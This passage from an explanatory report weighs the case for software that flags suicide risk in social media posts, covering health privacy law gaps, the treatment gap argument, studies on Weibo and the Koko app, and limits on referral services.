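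US federal law leaves a wider gap, because the main health privacy law covers health providers, insurers and their contractors, but not social media platforms as such. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, explicitly covers health information that an algorithm infers from other data.

### People whom no clinician would otherwise see

Supporters of these tools argue that they should not be judged by clinical standards, because they reach people who have no clinician. *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) makes this case for Weibo, arguing that existing programmes wait for people to seek help, which many suicidal people have little motivation to do. The project therefore looked for users at risk and sent them direct messages.

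There is good evidence of a treatment gap. Jaroszewski and colleagues cite international estimates that only about 40% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the past year had received mental health treatment. In a survey cited by the RallyPoint researchers, about half of American servicemembers preferred to talk to a peer or partner when stressed, and only 4% to 7% preferred a medical or mental health professional.

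But these figures overstate how many people are out of clinicians' reach. Walsh and colleagues cite research showing that 77% of people who die by suicide had seen a primary care clinician in the previous year. Many of them were not receiving mental health treatment and may not have been asked about suicide. Clinicians could find some of these people by asking more often, without monitoring anyone's posts. The argument for monitoring is strongest for the remaining 23%.

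Software can reach those people only if they write something it can recognise. In the Weibo study that used questionnaires, nearly three-quarters of the people at high risk had not communicated about suicide on Weibo. Koko's users had already chosen to open a mental health app, but the app's classifier still missed more than a third of the posts that coders considered a crisis.

People may also not want the help on offer. Among the Koko users who were reluctant to contact a crisis service, 53% said they just wanted to chat and 43% did not want anyone to call the police. A system known for sending the police could drive away the people it is meant to reach. The Koko trial is the best support for the argument, but it tested a much gentler response, a message that people could read or ignore.

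Finally, clinical use requires services to refer people to. At the Geneva meeting, Margaret Meagher of Crisis Text Line, a text-message support service, said platforms and AI tools already send people in distress to human services, often without coordination, clinical standards or funding for those services. Saisha M of the Mariwala Health Initiative, an Indian mental health organisation, added that referrals have little value where the health system is too poorly funded to take people in. In such places, more accurate software would mainly lengthen the list of people waiting for help.
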